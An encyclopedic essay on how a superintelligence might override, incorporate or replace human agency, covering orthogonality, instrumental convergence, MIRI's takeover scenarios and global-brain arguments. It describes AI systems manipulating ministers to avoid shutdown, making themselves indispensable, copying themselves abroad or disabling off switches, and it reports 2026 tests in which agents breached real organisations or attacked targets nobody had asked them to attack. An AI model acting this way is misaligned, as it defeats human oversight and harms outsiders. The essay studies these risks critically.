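# Could a superintelligence absorb human agency, and what would human viewpoints be to it?

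## What it would mean for a machine to absorb a human agent

Absorption is a general term for human agency losing its independence because a larger system has taken over its role. Here that system is a superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every kind of thinking. Philosophers, computer scientists and, lately, the heads of AI companies disagree about what would happen to people's choices if someone built one, and about whether human viewpoints would matter to it at all.

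The idea of a single larger mind is older than the electronic computer. In the 1930s the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that scholars everywhere would keep up to date and anyone could consult. It had no will of its own, and Wells wanted it to help people think together. Later writers on the "global brain" went further and pictured people as working parts of a planetary network. In 1965 I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine than itself, which could do the same again. Good called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. In the 2000s the philosopher Nick Bostrom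 added a political term, the singleton, for a single decision-making body at the highest level with no rival able to check it. An elected world government would be a singleton, so the word does not imply that people have lost anything. A superintelligence would not have to be a singleton, since several might hold each other in check. If one were, people would have no rival power to turn to for help against it.

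### What an agent needs

Agency is the capacity to form aims, choose between options for reasons, and have the choice make a difference to what happens. A hospital doctor exercises it when she decides whether a frail patient of eighty gets an operation or drugs alone. She wants the patient home and living tolerably. She weighs the danger of the anaesthetic against the danger of waiting, and when she writes the order, the staff carry it out. She also has a viewpoint, her own way of experiencing, judging and valuing the world, which makes her an observer. Viewpoint and agency are separable, since a patient who can neither move nor speak may have a rich viewpoint and almost no agency.

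Philosophers disagree about what an agent needs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts contemporary positions into three. On the intentional view, an agent acts on beliefs and desires. Someone who wants coffee and believes the cup holds coffee reaches for it. On the non-intentional view, a person who jumps up to dance when the music starts is also acting, even without a plan. The hierarchical view gives special weight to agents who can endorse or reject their own desires. A dog eats because it is hungry, while a person can ask why she eats under stress and resolve to stop.

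AI researchers usually define agency less strictly. Among the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, the loosest comes from Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, where an agent is anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat is an agent by this definition. A stricter one, from Shavit and colleagues, covers systems whose actions consistently contribute to goals over a long period even though nobody specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's own account doesn't require human-like mental states, since a robot can cross a room and do complicated work there without beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

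*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) reviews two further, opposing positions. The philosopher Christian List counts as an agent any entity that has states representing how things are, states encoding how it would like them to be, and the capacity to act on both. Firms, courts and states qualify, so an agent can have other agents as parts. Enactivists ground agency in the organisation of living things. For them, an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, have norms that come from what it needs to exist, and actively regulate its exchanges with those surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude on this basis that current large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not agents.

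Even if the enactivists are right, the worry about absorption remains, because a system can take over somebody's role whether or not it counts as an agent. The dispute matters more for deciding whether the doctor is still an agent. If goal-directed behaviour is enough, she remains one as long as she is working to get patients treated, whoever set the goals. If an agent must be able to reflect on her aims and change them, she could lose her agency while working as hard as ever.

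### Five things that "absorb" can mean

Suppose the doctor orders drugs, but the system that runs the operating list, the pharmacy and the ward's machines has the patient operated on anyway. This is **overriding**, where people still choose but the system decides what happens whatever they choose. When the doctor also favours the operation, the patient gets what she ordered, so she may not discover for months that her orders have no effect. Even then, the system is overriding her if the patient would still have been operated on had she ordered drugs.

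Under **incorporation**, the doctor's orders do have effects, and the system may even depend on them. People still act, but as parts of a larger system whose aims may differ from theirs. The system picks which patients she sees and which findings reach her screen. She treats each patient as well as she can. Together, several hundred doctors' decent decisions produce a hospital that empties its beds as fast as possible, an aim she never adopted and may not know about. Hospital administrators already do some of this without AI. Whether the doctor loses her agency this way is an old dispute about organisations. Fourie relates that Peter French argued that a corporation's decision rules turn its members' acts into decisions of the corporation itself, while Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, whose intentions the corporation shapes and carries out. On Velasquez's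 account, the incorporated doctor is still the source of what she does, though this doesn't change which aim the hospital serves.

She can also lose her agency without anyone overruling or enlisting her. In **gradual loss**, people hand over one decision after another until their choices no longer affect anything important. The system first reads scans, because it reads them better, then proposes doses, and later drafts the whole treatment order for her to sign. Each step is sensible. Ten years later she is still allowed to change any order, but she is out of practice, has ninety seconds per patient and could not say what was wrong with a bad draft. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a failure-mode analysis, describes the same problem in institutions, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run essential services afterwards.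 Writers on gradual disempowerment fear this for whole societies.

**Substitution** is stranger, because the outcome may be just what the doctor wanted. The system acts on its model of what she would choose instead of asking her. It has twenty years of her notes, predicts that she would give this patient drugs, and orders them while she is asleep. If the model is accurate, her values have shaped the treatment, but she has not chosen anything. She has also lost the chance to make a choice the model did not predict. If she had walked into the room and heard the patient talk about a granddaughter's wedding in June, she might have changed her mind for a reason that is not in her old notes.

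In a **merger**, two or more minds become one mind with a single viewpoint. If the doctor's brain were joined closely enough to the system, the two would form a single judgement of the patient, and there would be no separate doctor for the system to consult or overrule. Whether the doctor would still be alive depends on what one thinks makes a person the same person over time. Someone who thinks she would not be will regard merger as a way of dying.

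One of these can lead to another. A model of the doctor introduced to cover night shifts gives her less reason to come in by day, and a system that has been invited to make every decision is well placed to ignore her when she objects. But a claim about one still needs its own support. Evidence that doctors sign drafts without reading them supports a gradual loss of agency, but it does not show that a system would defy a doctor who read the draft and rejected it.

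Absorption keeps some part of the doctor in use, whether her work, her signature, a model of her or a mind she has entered. Killing people is not one of the five because it takes over nothing, although it would end the doctor's agency more surely than any of them. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise separate extinction, in which no living human remains, from permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and has no realistic way to regain it. Disempowered people could still be numerous and materially prosperous. The distinction matters because a machine with good reasons to keep people alive might have no reason to leave them in charge.

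### An attempt to measure it

Sienicki and Sienicki also sketch a possible way to track the loss. They define *H* as the level of effective human agency at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). A high level requires that people can in practice, through their institutions, shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They do not have to supervise every action of every machine.

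Next to this level they put a probability. Let *F* be some hazardous process that involves AI, sudden or slow, and let *E* be the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Then

*Q* = P(not *E* | *F*) = 1 − P(*E* | *F*)

is the chance that people keep their agency, or get it back, given that the process is under way. *H* describes how things stand and *Q* how they are likely to end, so a low value of one does not imply a low value of the other.

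The hospital example, with invented numbers, shows how *H* and *Q* can differ. A fault locks every doctor out of the ordering system for a fortnight, and the system treats patients by itself. *H* is close to 0, but *Q* might be 0.95 because the staff rehearsed with paper orders last month and engineers are on their way. In another hospital, on what looks like a normal working day, the doctors still rewrite a third of the system's drafts, and *H* might be 0.8. But *Q* might be 0.2, because the hospital has stopped training juniors to work unaided, the last people who could run a ward without the system retire in five years, and no other supplier exists.

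Even 0.2 is only a forecast. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that neither number can establish that people have passed the point of recovery. That requires an explanation of why no realistic way back remains, and a failure to recover by a particular date is not enough. Their sum of existential risk also includes a separate term for futures that go permanently wrong without any catastrophe, which is where a slow loss of agency would fall.

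*H* is still unfinished as a measure. Its range from 0 to 1 is admittedly "not a calibrated scale", and it leaves unresolved how influence divides among people, so a world steered by fifty executives has no obvious score. It also fits some meanings of absorption better than others. Overriding and gradual loss would both lower *H*. With substitution, the score depends on whether people can still challenge the model that acts for them, however faithfully it serves their wishes. *H* cannot measure merger, because nobody could say which part of the influence was human.

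### How far off superintelligence is

No system of late 2026 is a superintelligence as defined above, although the best ones now do some kinds of thinking at a level few or no people can match. On November 21, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, two organisations that had independently reviewed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since 1859, said they were confident that it was correct. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, had worked on the proof for about six weeks with the company's model Claude. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reports fast gains that are getting harder to measure. But models are weaker at judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its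 staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts its agents' unaided success at 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the March figure, and at 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. All these results measure skill, so they don't show what a far more skilled system would do with the people around it.

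People disagree about how quickly AI is approaching superintelligence, partly because they define the word differently. Fourie cites a definition on which a superintelligence must surpass the sum of human intelligence, whereas the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, includes systems that could fully automate AI research, and sees a substantial chance of those in 2027. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports an estimate from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders cannot properly check METR's wider conclusions, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr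 Wang, whose company is trying to build superintelligence, says that it is arriving and that the remaining gaps are know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*. The writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, instead concludes from the companies' own data that AI manages far shorter tasks on real work inside OpenAI and Google than the benchmark trends predict, and that the gap is growing. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely, but a realistic possibility, that 2027 will bring a point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer, for practical purposes, change the outcome.

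## The view that a superintelligence would override human choices

A superintelligence might override people without having anything against them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplied much of the reasoning behind this view, and the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since defended a stronger version. Bostrom described a danger and attached conditions to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction if anyone builds such a system with anything like present methods. Their case has four premises:

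1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Almost any final goal gives an agent reasons to gain resources and prevent interference.
3. People are agents who can interfere.
4. A sufficiently capable system could stop them.

If all four premises hold, the system has a reason to override people and the means to do it, but it might still hold back because of something else it wants. Thorstad (2026) writes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So the argument needs a fifth premise, that nothing else the system wants outweighs what it would gain by overriding people, and most of the disagreement is about this premise.

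### Why human agency would be the target

*The Problem*, published by MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, describes three routes to disaster. The system could use up the air, water, sunlight and matter that people need to live. Its machinery could heat and pollute the Earth until nothing biological survived. Or it could remove people as competitors for control. The first two would kill any living thing in the way, as builders kill the crabgrass on a construction site. Soares described this kind of death on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if such systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

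Only competition for control concerns people as agents, because people, unlike crabgrass, can switch a system off, retrain it to pursue something else, or build a second superintelligence with different goals. But people who are misinformed or denied access to its controls can't do these things, so a system whose only goal was to prevent interference could achieve it without physically harming anyone. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even a system devoted to human welfare could protect people and still have an incentive to weaken their power to overrule it.

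Suppose a cabinet will vote next month on whether to shut down the system that runs the national power grid. The system has three ways to stay on.

A superintelligence could override people's choices by persuading them. Suppose ministers are voting on whether to keep such a system. It sends them accurate but selected reports, flatters one of them and frightens another, and they vote to keep it. If it could have persuaded any minister who wavered, the result would have been the same whatever they had wanted at the start. This may be hard to recognise as overriding because their vote still counts. According to The Spectator, Yudkowsky and Soares write in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a new superintelligence would probably need people to let it operate at first, and might have to manipulate them. The article adds that a machine in that position would be showing its weakness,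 because people could still switch it off.

The more people depend on a superintelligence, the more harm shutting it down would do. The ministers could still vote to shut it down, but they would have to accept weeks without power in the hospitals. MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to make itself indispensable, or undetectable, until it can strike decisively. Such dependence could also grow without the system planning it, as with gradual loss.

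A superintelligence could override human choices by force. If ministers voted to shut it down, it could keep running if it had copied itself abroad or disabled the switch. To override everyone's choices permanently, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that its holder can get its way whatever anyone else does.

### Whether intelligence brings good aims with it

Bostrom calls the first premise the orthogonality thesis. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and argues that this skill can serve almost any goal. For example, a superb planner could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

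Bostrom rejects the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover what is morally right and therefore do it. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, he argues, a system could be brilliant at planning and lack the faculty needed to fully understand them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but such a man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

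That makes a strong case for the thesis as a claim about what is possible. It doesn't settle which goals people will build into a system, and Bostrom doesn't claim that a good goal would be easy to install. MIRI is pessimistic because engineers train today's systems rather than writing goals into them. Natural selection favored humans who left descendants, but the humans it produced acquired a taste for sugar and fat, which was a good guide to nutritious food until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for the goals their makers intended.

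Thorstad answers that the recorded failures of this kind are small and often involve very simple systems, such as a game-playing agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. He also tested GPT-4o, now an old model, on a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them because it was told to cure cancer quickly. Asked whether it would do that, GPT-4o refused for the right moral reasons.

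This is evidence against the idea of a genius that takes every instruction literally, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with a real chance to take control. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that an AI could correctly predict human disapproval and go ahead anyway. The decisive test would be to give a superintelligence that chance and watch, which nobody can do safely. But the lack of a test also limits how confident MIRI can be, because its forecast relies on a comparison with evolution, which never checked its results or tried to correct them.

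### Whether power would be worth having

An instrumental goal is one pursued only because it helps to achieve another goal. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, systems with a wide range of final goals would share the same few instrumental goals: to survive, to keep their present goals, to think better, to improve their technology and to acquire resources. For example, a system whose only final goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if next year it is still running, still has that goal and has more computers.

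Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes this exact. He assumes an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes by the agent's own standards, weighted by their probabilities. Call any such spread of probabilities over outcomes a lottery. Let *L*(*A*) be the set of lotteries the agent can bring about from position *A*, and let *u*(*l*) be the expected utility of lottery *l*. If *A* offers everything that *B* offers, then the agent can do at least as well from *A*, whatever it wants:

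*L*(*B*) ⊆ *L*(*A*) implies max *u*(*l*) over *L*(*A*) ≥ max *u*(*l*) over *L*(*B*).

Survival usually fits this pattern. A destroyed agent gets only the lottery that results from doing nothing, and it could have had roughly the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

Most real options open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still reliably indicate which one an agent with unknown goals is likelier to choose. An agent that is happy with most outcomes wants the power to rule out the few terrible ones, while one that is hard to please wants the power to make its few favourites likelier. Nobody can say which power is greater without knowing the agent's goals. This difficulty mostly disappears when an option offers near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty.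 Almost any agent of Tarsney's kind would want that, and some would give up or risk a great deal for it. The second premise is therefore most reliable for systems strong enough to satisfy the fourth.

Alexander Turner and colleagues took a different approach in 2021 by counting goals. In their model, an agent moves between states, and one state, shutdown, has no exit. Thorstad gives an example with eight states, in which the agent values shutdown at 3 and nothing else above 2, so it switches itself off. Shuffling those eight values among the states puts the 3 somewhere other than shutdown in seven arrangements out of eight, and the agent usually has a reason to stay on. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* predicts from results of this type that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world.

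Thorstad doubts that the shuffling reveals much about any actual agent. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If those two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he nearly became a robber, because his upbringing didn't assign values at random, and neither does AI training. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same theorem, most shufflings now favour entering Dreamland and never leaving. If that prediction holds, builders have an easy way to make such agents safe. If it is wrong, because any sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to shutdown too.

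I think the objection succeeds against the counting argument and leaves Tarsney's simpler point standing.

The open question is how far a system would go in pursuing power. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control. The arguments for the first claim are good, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on the third. A system could override human choices without going that far. If it defeats one shutdown order, it has overridden the people who gave the order, even if they still govern everything else.

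### What AI agents did in 2026

Three disclosures from 2026 are relevant to motive. METR reported in August that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In September, according to The Next Web, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked simulated targets that nobody had asked it to attack.

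METR judged that the Hugging Face agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. This fits the second premise well, because a narrow aim gave the agents a reason to harm an outsider they had no other reason to harm. It doesn't show that they wanted lasting control or cared whether people could overrule them later. They were also doing a hacking exercise, so breaking into systems was close to their assigned task.

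### Whether people could still interfere

The third premise is plainly true today, but it is in tension with the fourth. The more a system surpasses people, the less they threaten it and the less reason it has to target their agency. MIRI allows for this and argues that a system too powerful for people to threaten would destroy them anyway, as a side effect of what it builds. Human agency would be a target mainly while people could still act against the system, for instance by building a rival.

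MIRI's minimum case for the fourth premise is a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each week they would do about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but expects such minds to find ways to need fewer of them. No one knows how much that would help. Chess programs easily beat people, but chess has fixed rules and a visible board. A system trying to take over a country would depend on factories, soldiers and facts that it couldn't work out by thinking alone.

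### Rivals, limited goals and slow gains

If several superintelligences check one another, the fourth premise fails for each of them individually, because people might have a powerful ally. The second premise is also weaker. Bostrom accepts that an agent facing competitors of similar power may not find it worthwhile to gather more resources, and that rivalry complicates its reasons for doing so in ways nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a balance would form. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they warn of a mind that would use its first-mover advantage to dominate its region of the universe and shut out every other perspective.

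Even a stable balance might do little for people, because rivalry protects them only if at least one rival has some reason to take their side. *Precedents for the unprecedented* recalls the Scramble for Africa, in which European states negotiated among themselves to divide up the continent. The states restrained one another, but they paid little attention to the people who lived there, whose choices had almost no effect on the result.

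Limited goals challenge the second premise more directly, but only if they really are limited. In the Future of Life Institute's example, Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom has the modest-sounding goal of filling one cauldron, but if it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will use them to become a little surer. Bostrom makes the same point about a system whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips and which keeps checking its count. He adds that this happens only if the extra checking uses up nothing that matters to the system and it has nothing better to do. A system would have little reason to take over anything if it stopped once it was sure enough, or if its goal included a penalty for effort.

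AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* traces the conflict to agents wanting as much as possible. If one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube, they could settle on red cubes, until energy runs short and each needs all of it. But an agent can pursue a goal without wanting as much as possible. Whether training produces agents that always want more is an engineering question that can't be settled from the premises.

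If a system gains power slowly, the fourth premise is false for as long as people can still stop it, because they have time to notice and correct bad behaviour. On Tarsney's analysis, the second premise also predicts less during this period, because near-absolute power is still out of reach. But a system that expected to be stronger later would have a reason to behave well in the meantime. Bostrom warns that an agent which cooperates because it benefits from doing so will stop once it expects to do better otherwise. Delay therefore helps only if people use it to find out what the system wants. A long record of good behaviour is poor evidence of that, and people may come to depend on the system in the meantime.

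### The reply from history

Some critics reply that agents with conflicting aims seldom fight until one is destroyed. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away and find it easier to catch rodents near the monkeys. Swimmers avoid jellyfish instead of trying to exterminate them, and most people ignore plankton. Rival companies often look for new customers instead of trying to ruin each other. The critics add that greater ability needn't change this pattern, because it makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as attack.

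The usual answer is that these arrangements held between parties of comparable power. MIRI makes the related argument that trade benefits a stronger party only until it can gain more by overpowering the weaker one. People stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars. *Resources for Chapter 5*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, extends this to people, arguing that they are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem.

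A weak party can do well without comparable power if it supplies something the strong party can't easily replace, or if attacking it would do the strong party more harm than good. People are far more powerful than bees but look after them because nobody has a cheaper way to pollinate an orchard. A superintelligence would probably have more substitutes for people than people have for bees, though how many is a guess.

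Many of the critics' examples are also pairs that rarely interact. A superintelligence would have more reason to deal with people than a swimmer has to deal with plankton, because it would start out in human data centres, running on human electricity, and people could turn it off. The examples also mostly concern whether the weaker party survived. Beekeepers, for instance, keep their bees alive but decide where the hives go. The historical record gives some reason to doubt that a superintelligence would wipe people out, but much less reason to expect that it would let them overrule it.

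## The view that people would become working parts of a larger system

A superintelligence that incorporated people might use them much as a beekeeper uses bees. The beekeeper decides where the hives go, and the bees pollinate the orchard by doing what they would have done anyway. The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that people who use digital devices are becoming parts of a "global brain". The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg ask whether people and AI could become a single unit of natural selection, which is a much stricter criterion than being parts of a global brain.

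### The Global Brain Argument

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, gives the argument four premises:

1. AI keeps improving until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
2. At least one hyperintelligent system is a global brain, with an integrated worldwide presence on the internet that includes, or cooperates with, the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become two-way nodes in a global brain by connecting to it.
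4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of the global brain.

It follows that connected people become part of a global brain.

Schneider calls a system hyperintelligent if it is a superintelligence or a "savant", which far outperforms people at some tasks but fails at others that most adults can do. She counts large language models as savants because they can write ten pages in seconds but invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is using them. On this definition hyperintelligence already exists, so the argument doesn't require a superintelligence. If it holds, it could hold for systems built from chatbots and search engines, and a superintelligence would make the larger system more capable.

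Schneider provisionally defines a global brain as a hyperintelligent artificial system with five features. It is a complex adaptive system, like an economy, whose many parts adjust to one another and produce behaviour that nobody would expect from the parts alone. It draws on a large share of the internet's content. It has many of the human brain's abilities, such as attention, memory and prediction. Its nodes include data centres, sensors and human users. Either it sets and pursues its own goals, which makes it "autonomous", or an organisation controls it, which makes it "leashed in". A system that is usually leashed in could still have autonomous parts.

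Her example is Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its mail, maps, documents and search services share data and AI models. Someone whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really opt out. She expects companies and governments to connect such services further because they gain from it. Drivers want phones that unlock and locate their cars, and a state that watches its population wants to link faces to recorded speech and text.

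Human control of the system would not free the people who have become parts of it. The doctor absorbed into her hospital's system is a working part whether the hospital's owners control it or have lost control. If they do control it, a court or parliament can at least hold them to account.

A node is anything that supplies the system with sensory input or computes something for it. A fixed camera on a beach is a one-way node, since it sends pictures and receives nothing back. Someone scrolling through TikTok is a two-way node, or "d-node" (for "dynamical"). What she watches affects what the algorithm shows her next, which in turn affects what she believes and does. Brain implants would tighten this loop, but Schneider doesn't rely on them, because a phone is enough, healthy people may refuse the surgery, and regulators are slow.

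Schneider believes that the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes are true today. She can't tell whether a global brain exists, partly because governments may run "shadow megasystems" that combine public AI services with secret data. If none exists yet, she expects one within five to ten years of January 2025, when she finished the article, barring unforeseen circumstances. Her confidence about nodes needs a qualification, because nobody can be a node in a global brain that doesn't exist. She can show that many people already exchange signals with large AI services and would become nodes if those services grew into a global brain.

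### What the parts lose

When parts form a whole, the whole can do new things, but the parts usually lose some of their options. Schneider calls this loss dissolvence, a term she takes from the chemists Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. For example, a cell in a body can't act as freely as a cell living alone, and people who form a community give up some of what they could do under anarchy. In exchange, the whole processes information more efficiently. Schneider suggests that a global brain could develop through repeated exchanges of this kind.

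People can lose options without losing agency. Suppose two friends can each eat lunch at any of six times, which makes 36 combinations. If they agree to eat together, only six remain. They have given up five-sixths of their possibilities, but neither is less of an agent, because they chose the restriction and wanted what it gave them. Dissolvence damages agency when a person has no say in the restriction, or loses options that she had good reasons to keep. The comparison with cells doesn't show which kind of restriction a global brain would involve, because cells don't have reasons and never agreed to anything.

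### Systems that nobody designed

In 2023, Schneider and her colleague Kyle Kilian described what they call the megasystem control problem, which differs from the classic problem of controlling one AI system that outthinks the people in charge of it. AI systems built by rival organisations interact on the internet, and the interactions may produce behaviour that none of the builders intended. Schneider compares testing models one at a time to studying one bird to explain a flock. Each company can test and correct its own model, but no company or government has the authority or the means to correct behaviour that arises from the models' interactions.

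In a hospital, for instance, one firm's AI might draft treatment plans, another's might approve insurance claims, and a third's might order supplies. The drafting system learns which treatments insurers pay for quickly, and the ordering system stocks those. A year later the hospital has stopped offering another treatment, though no person decided to drop it and every system worked as its maker intended.

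Schneider's evidence for the problem includes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek and began to stockpile objects from their surroundings to gain an advantage over each other. This is good evidence that competing AI systems can find strategies nobody programmed, but weak evidence that systems from different companies would join into a larger one with its own goals, because a single company trained both teams for a simple game. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 also came from a single company.

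Schneider adds a network identification problem. Several networks can use the same app, each doing something different with the data, and some may belong to hidden actors. Even specialists may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. A user may therefore not know which systems she is a node in, or how many. This is bad for her agency, because she can't object to or leave a system she doesn't know about. It also complicates the Global Brain Argument, because if nobody can find the edge of a global brain, it is hard to say what puts a person inside it.

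### Whether exchanging signals makes someone a part

Schneider doesn't separately defend the last premise, that people who are nodes are also parts. She hardly needs to, because her definition of a global brain already counts human users among its nodes. But "part" then means little more than "node". Drivers in heavy traffic also exchange signals with a larger system. Each brakes because the car ahead does, and a jam forms that none of them wanted. They are part of the traffic in an ordinary sense, but each still decides where to go.

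Philosophers have looked for a stronger sense of "part" while asking the reverse question of when an object becomes part of a person's mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that minds can extend beyond the head. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. If the notebook functions as his memory, they argued, it is part of his mind. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that affecting a mental process is different from being part of it. A reading lamp affects what its owner learns without becoming part of her mind. Otto has to read the notebook, and its contents are not integrated with his other thoughts the way processes inside a brain are.

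Schneider leaves the dispute open, but she thinks brain implants could meet the objection. Clark imagined a woman, Diva, who can't do division after brain damage until surgeons give her a silicon chip that restores the skill. The chip seems to be part of her thinking, and it is hard to see why that would change if it did the same work over a wireless link from outside her skull. Someone using a laptop has nothing like this integration, and Schneider feels that a laptop does not extend the mind. She points out that its user can still be a two-way node.

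This saves the premise, but only in the sense in which the driver is part of the traffic. The extended mind thesis doesn't support the stronger sense either. Otto's notebook counts as part of Otto because it serves his aims. By the same reasoning, an AI system that a doctor consults could become part of her, which would increase her agency. She would become part of the system only if its aims governed how it used her. Signals pass both ways in both cases, so they can't settle which is part of the other, which depends on who controls whom.

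Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, ranks human–AI integration on five levels, from using a tool to sharing a single system of thought. A navigation system remains an outside aid, even though a driver may be unable to find her way without it. At the top level, the person and the AI would together maintain a memory of events, revise it over time and use it in many kinds of thinking. One sign of this would be that the person's recollections change the AI's record, and that what the AI retrieves then changes how she remembers. Shi lists this level as "Not established". Even if someone reached it, it wouldn't cover every way a person could become part of a larger system, because Shi also requires the shared memory to fit the person's own goals. A system that reshaped a person's memories to serve its own goals would fail that requirement, even though she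 would be very much a part of it.

### The biologists' stricter test

Rainey and Hochberg argue that humans and AI could come to function as "an integrated evolutionary individual subject to selection at the collective level", in an opening paragraph reproduced in Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). An evolutionary individual is a unit on which natural selection acts. The test for being one doesn't depend on what anybody thinks or remembers. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) sets out three conditions that human–AI composites would have to meet. They must differ from one another, reproduce, and pass on their traits to their offspring, so that selection can favour some composites over others.

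Natural selection can act on whole honeybee colonies because they differ from one another and found new colonies, which resemble the old ones because each comes from a single queen. Biologists call the formation of such a unit an evolutionary transition in individuality. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, selection then acts mainly on the whole, and the parts lose the ability to reproduce independently.

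Rules imposed from outside can lead two unrelated partners to start meeting the conditions. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, reports an experiment with two strains of one bacterium that differ only in whether they glow red or green. The researchers put equal amounts of both into 60 small wells, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they picked 30 wells, took two samples of about a hundred cells from each, and used them to start 60 new ones. When they picked at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but the mixtures survived when they picked the yellowest wells. Although the strains had no history of working together, making the mixtures reproduce and selecting them for yellowness was enough to keep them going.

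In the human version that Rainey imagined in 2023, a society makes everyone carry an AI device and gives each child a device with algorithms copied from the parents' devices. The child then inherits both genes and AI, and natural selection can favour some combinations over others. Rainey thought this could happen soon, even without anyone intending it, and worried that someone might engineer it maliciously. The experiment supports the biology but can't show that any society would impose such a rule or that people would obey it. In 2026 Rainey was setting out conditions, without predicting that anyone would meet them, according to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

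The 2026 article describes three routes to a human–AI individual. In one, AI remains an infrastructure that never reproduces. Today's large language models roughly fit this description. Their makers retrain them and carry the improvements into the next version, which is closer to Lamarck's inheritance of acquired traits than to Darwinian descent. Such systems may still affect human evolution. According to heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?*, Rainey and Hochberg believe AI already influences how people choose their partners. But only the people have offspring, so the human–AI composite does not reproduce. It would come closer to reproducing if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with a particular AI system.

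Schneider's global brain is an example of this route. She writes that market forces, computing costs and regulation would shape its development, and that this is not a Darwinian process. If there were only one global brain, there would also be no population for natural selection to act on.

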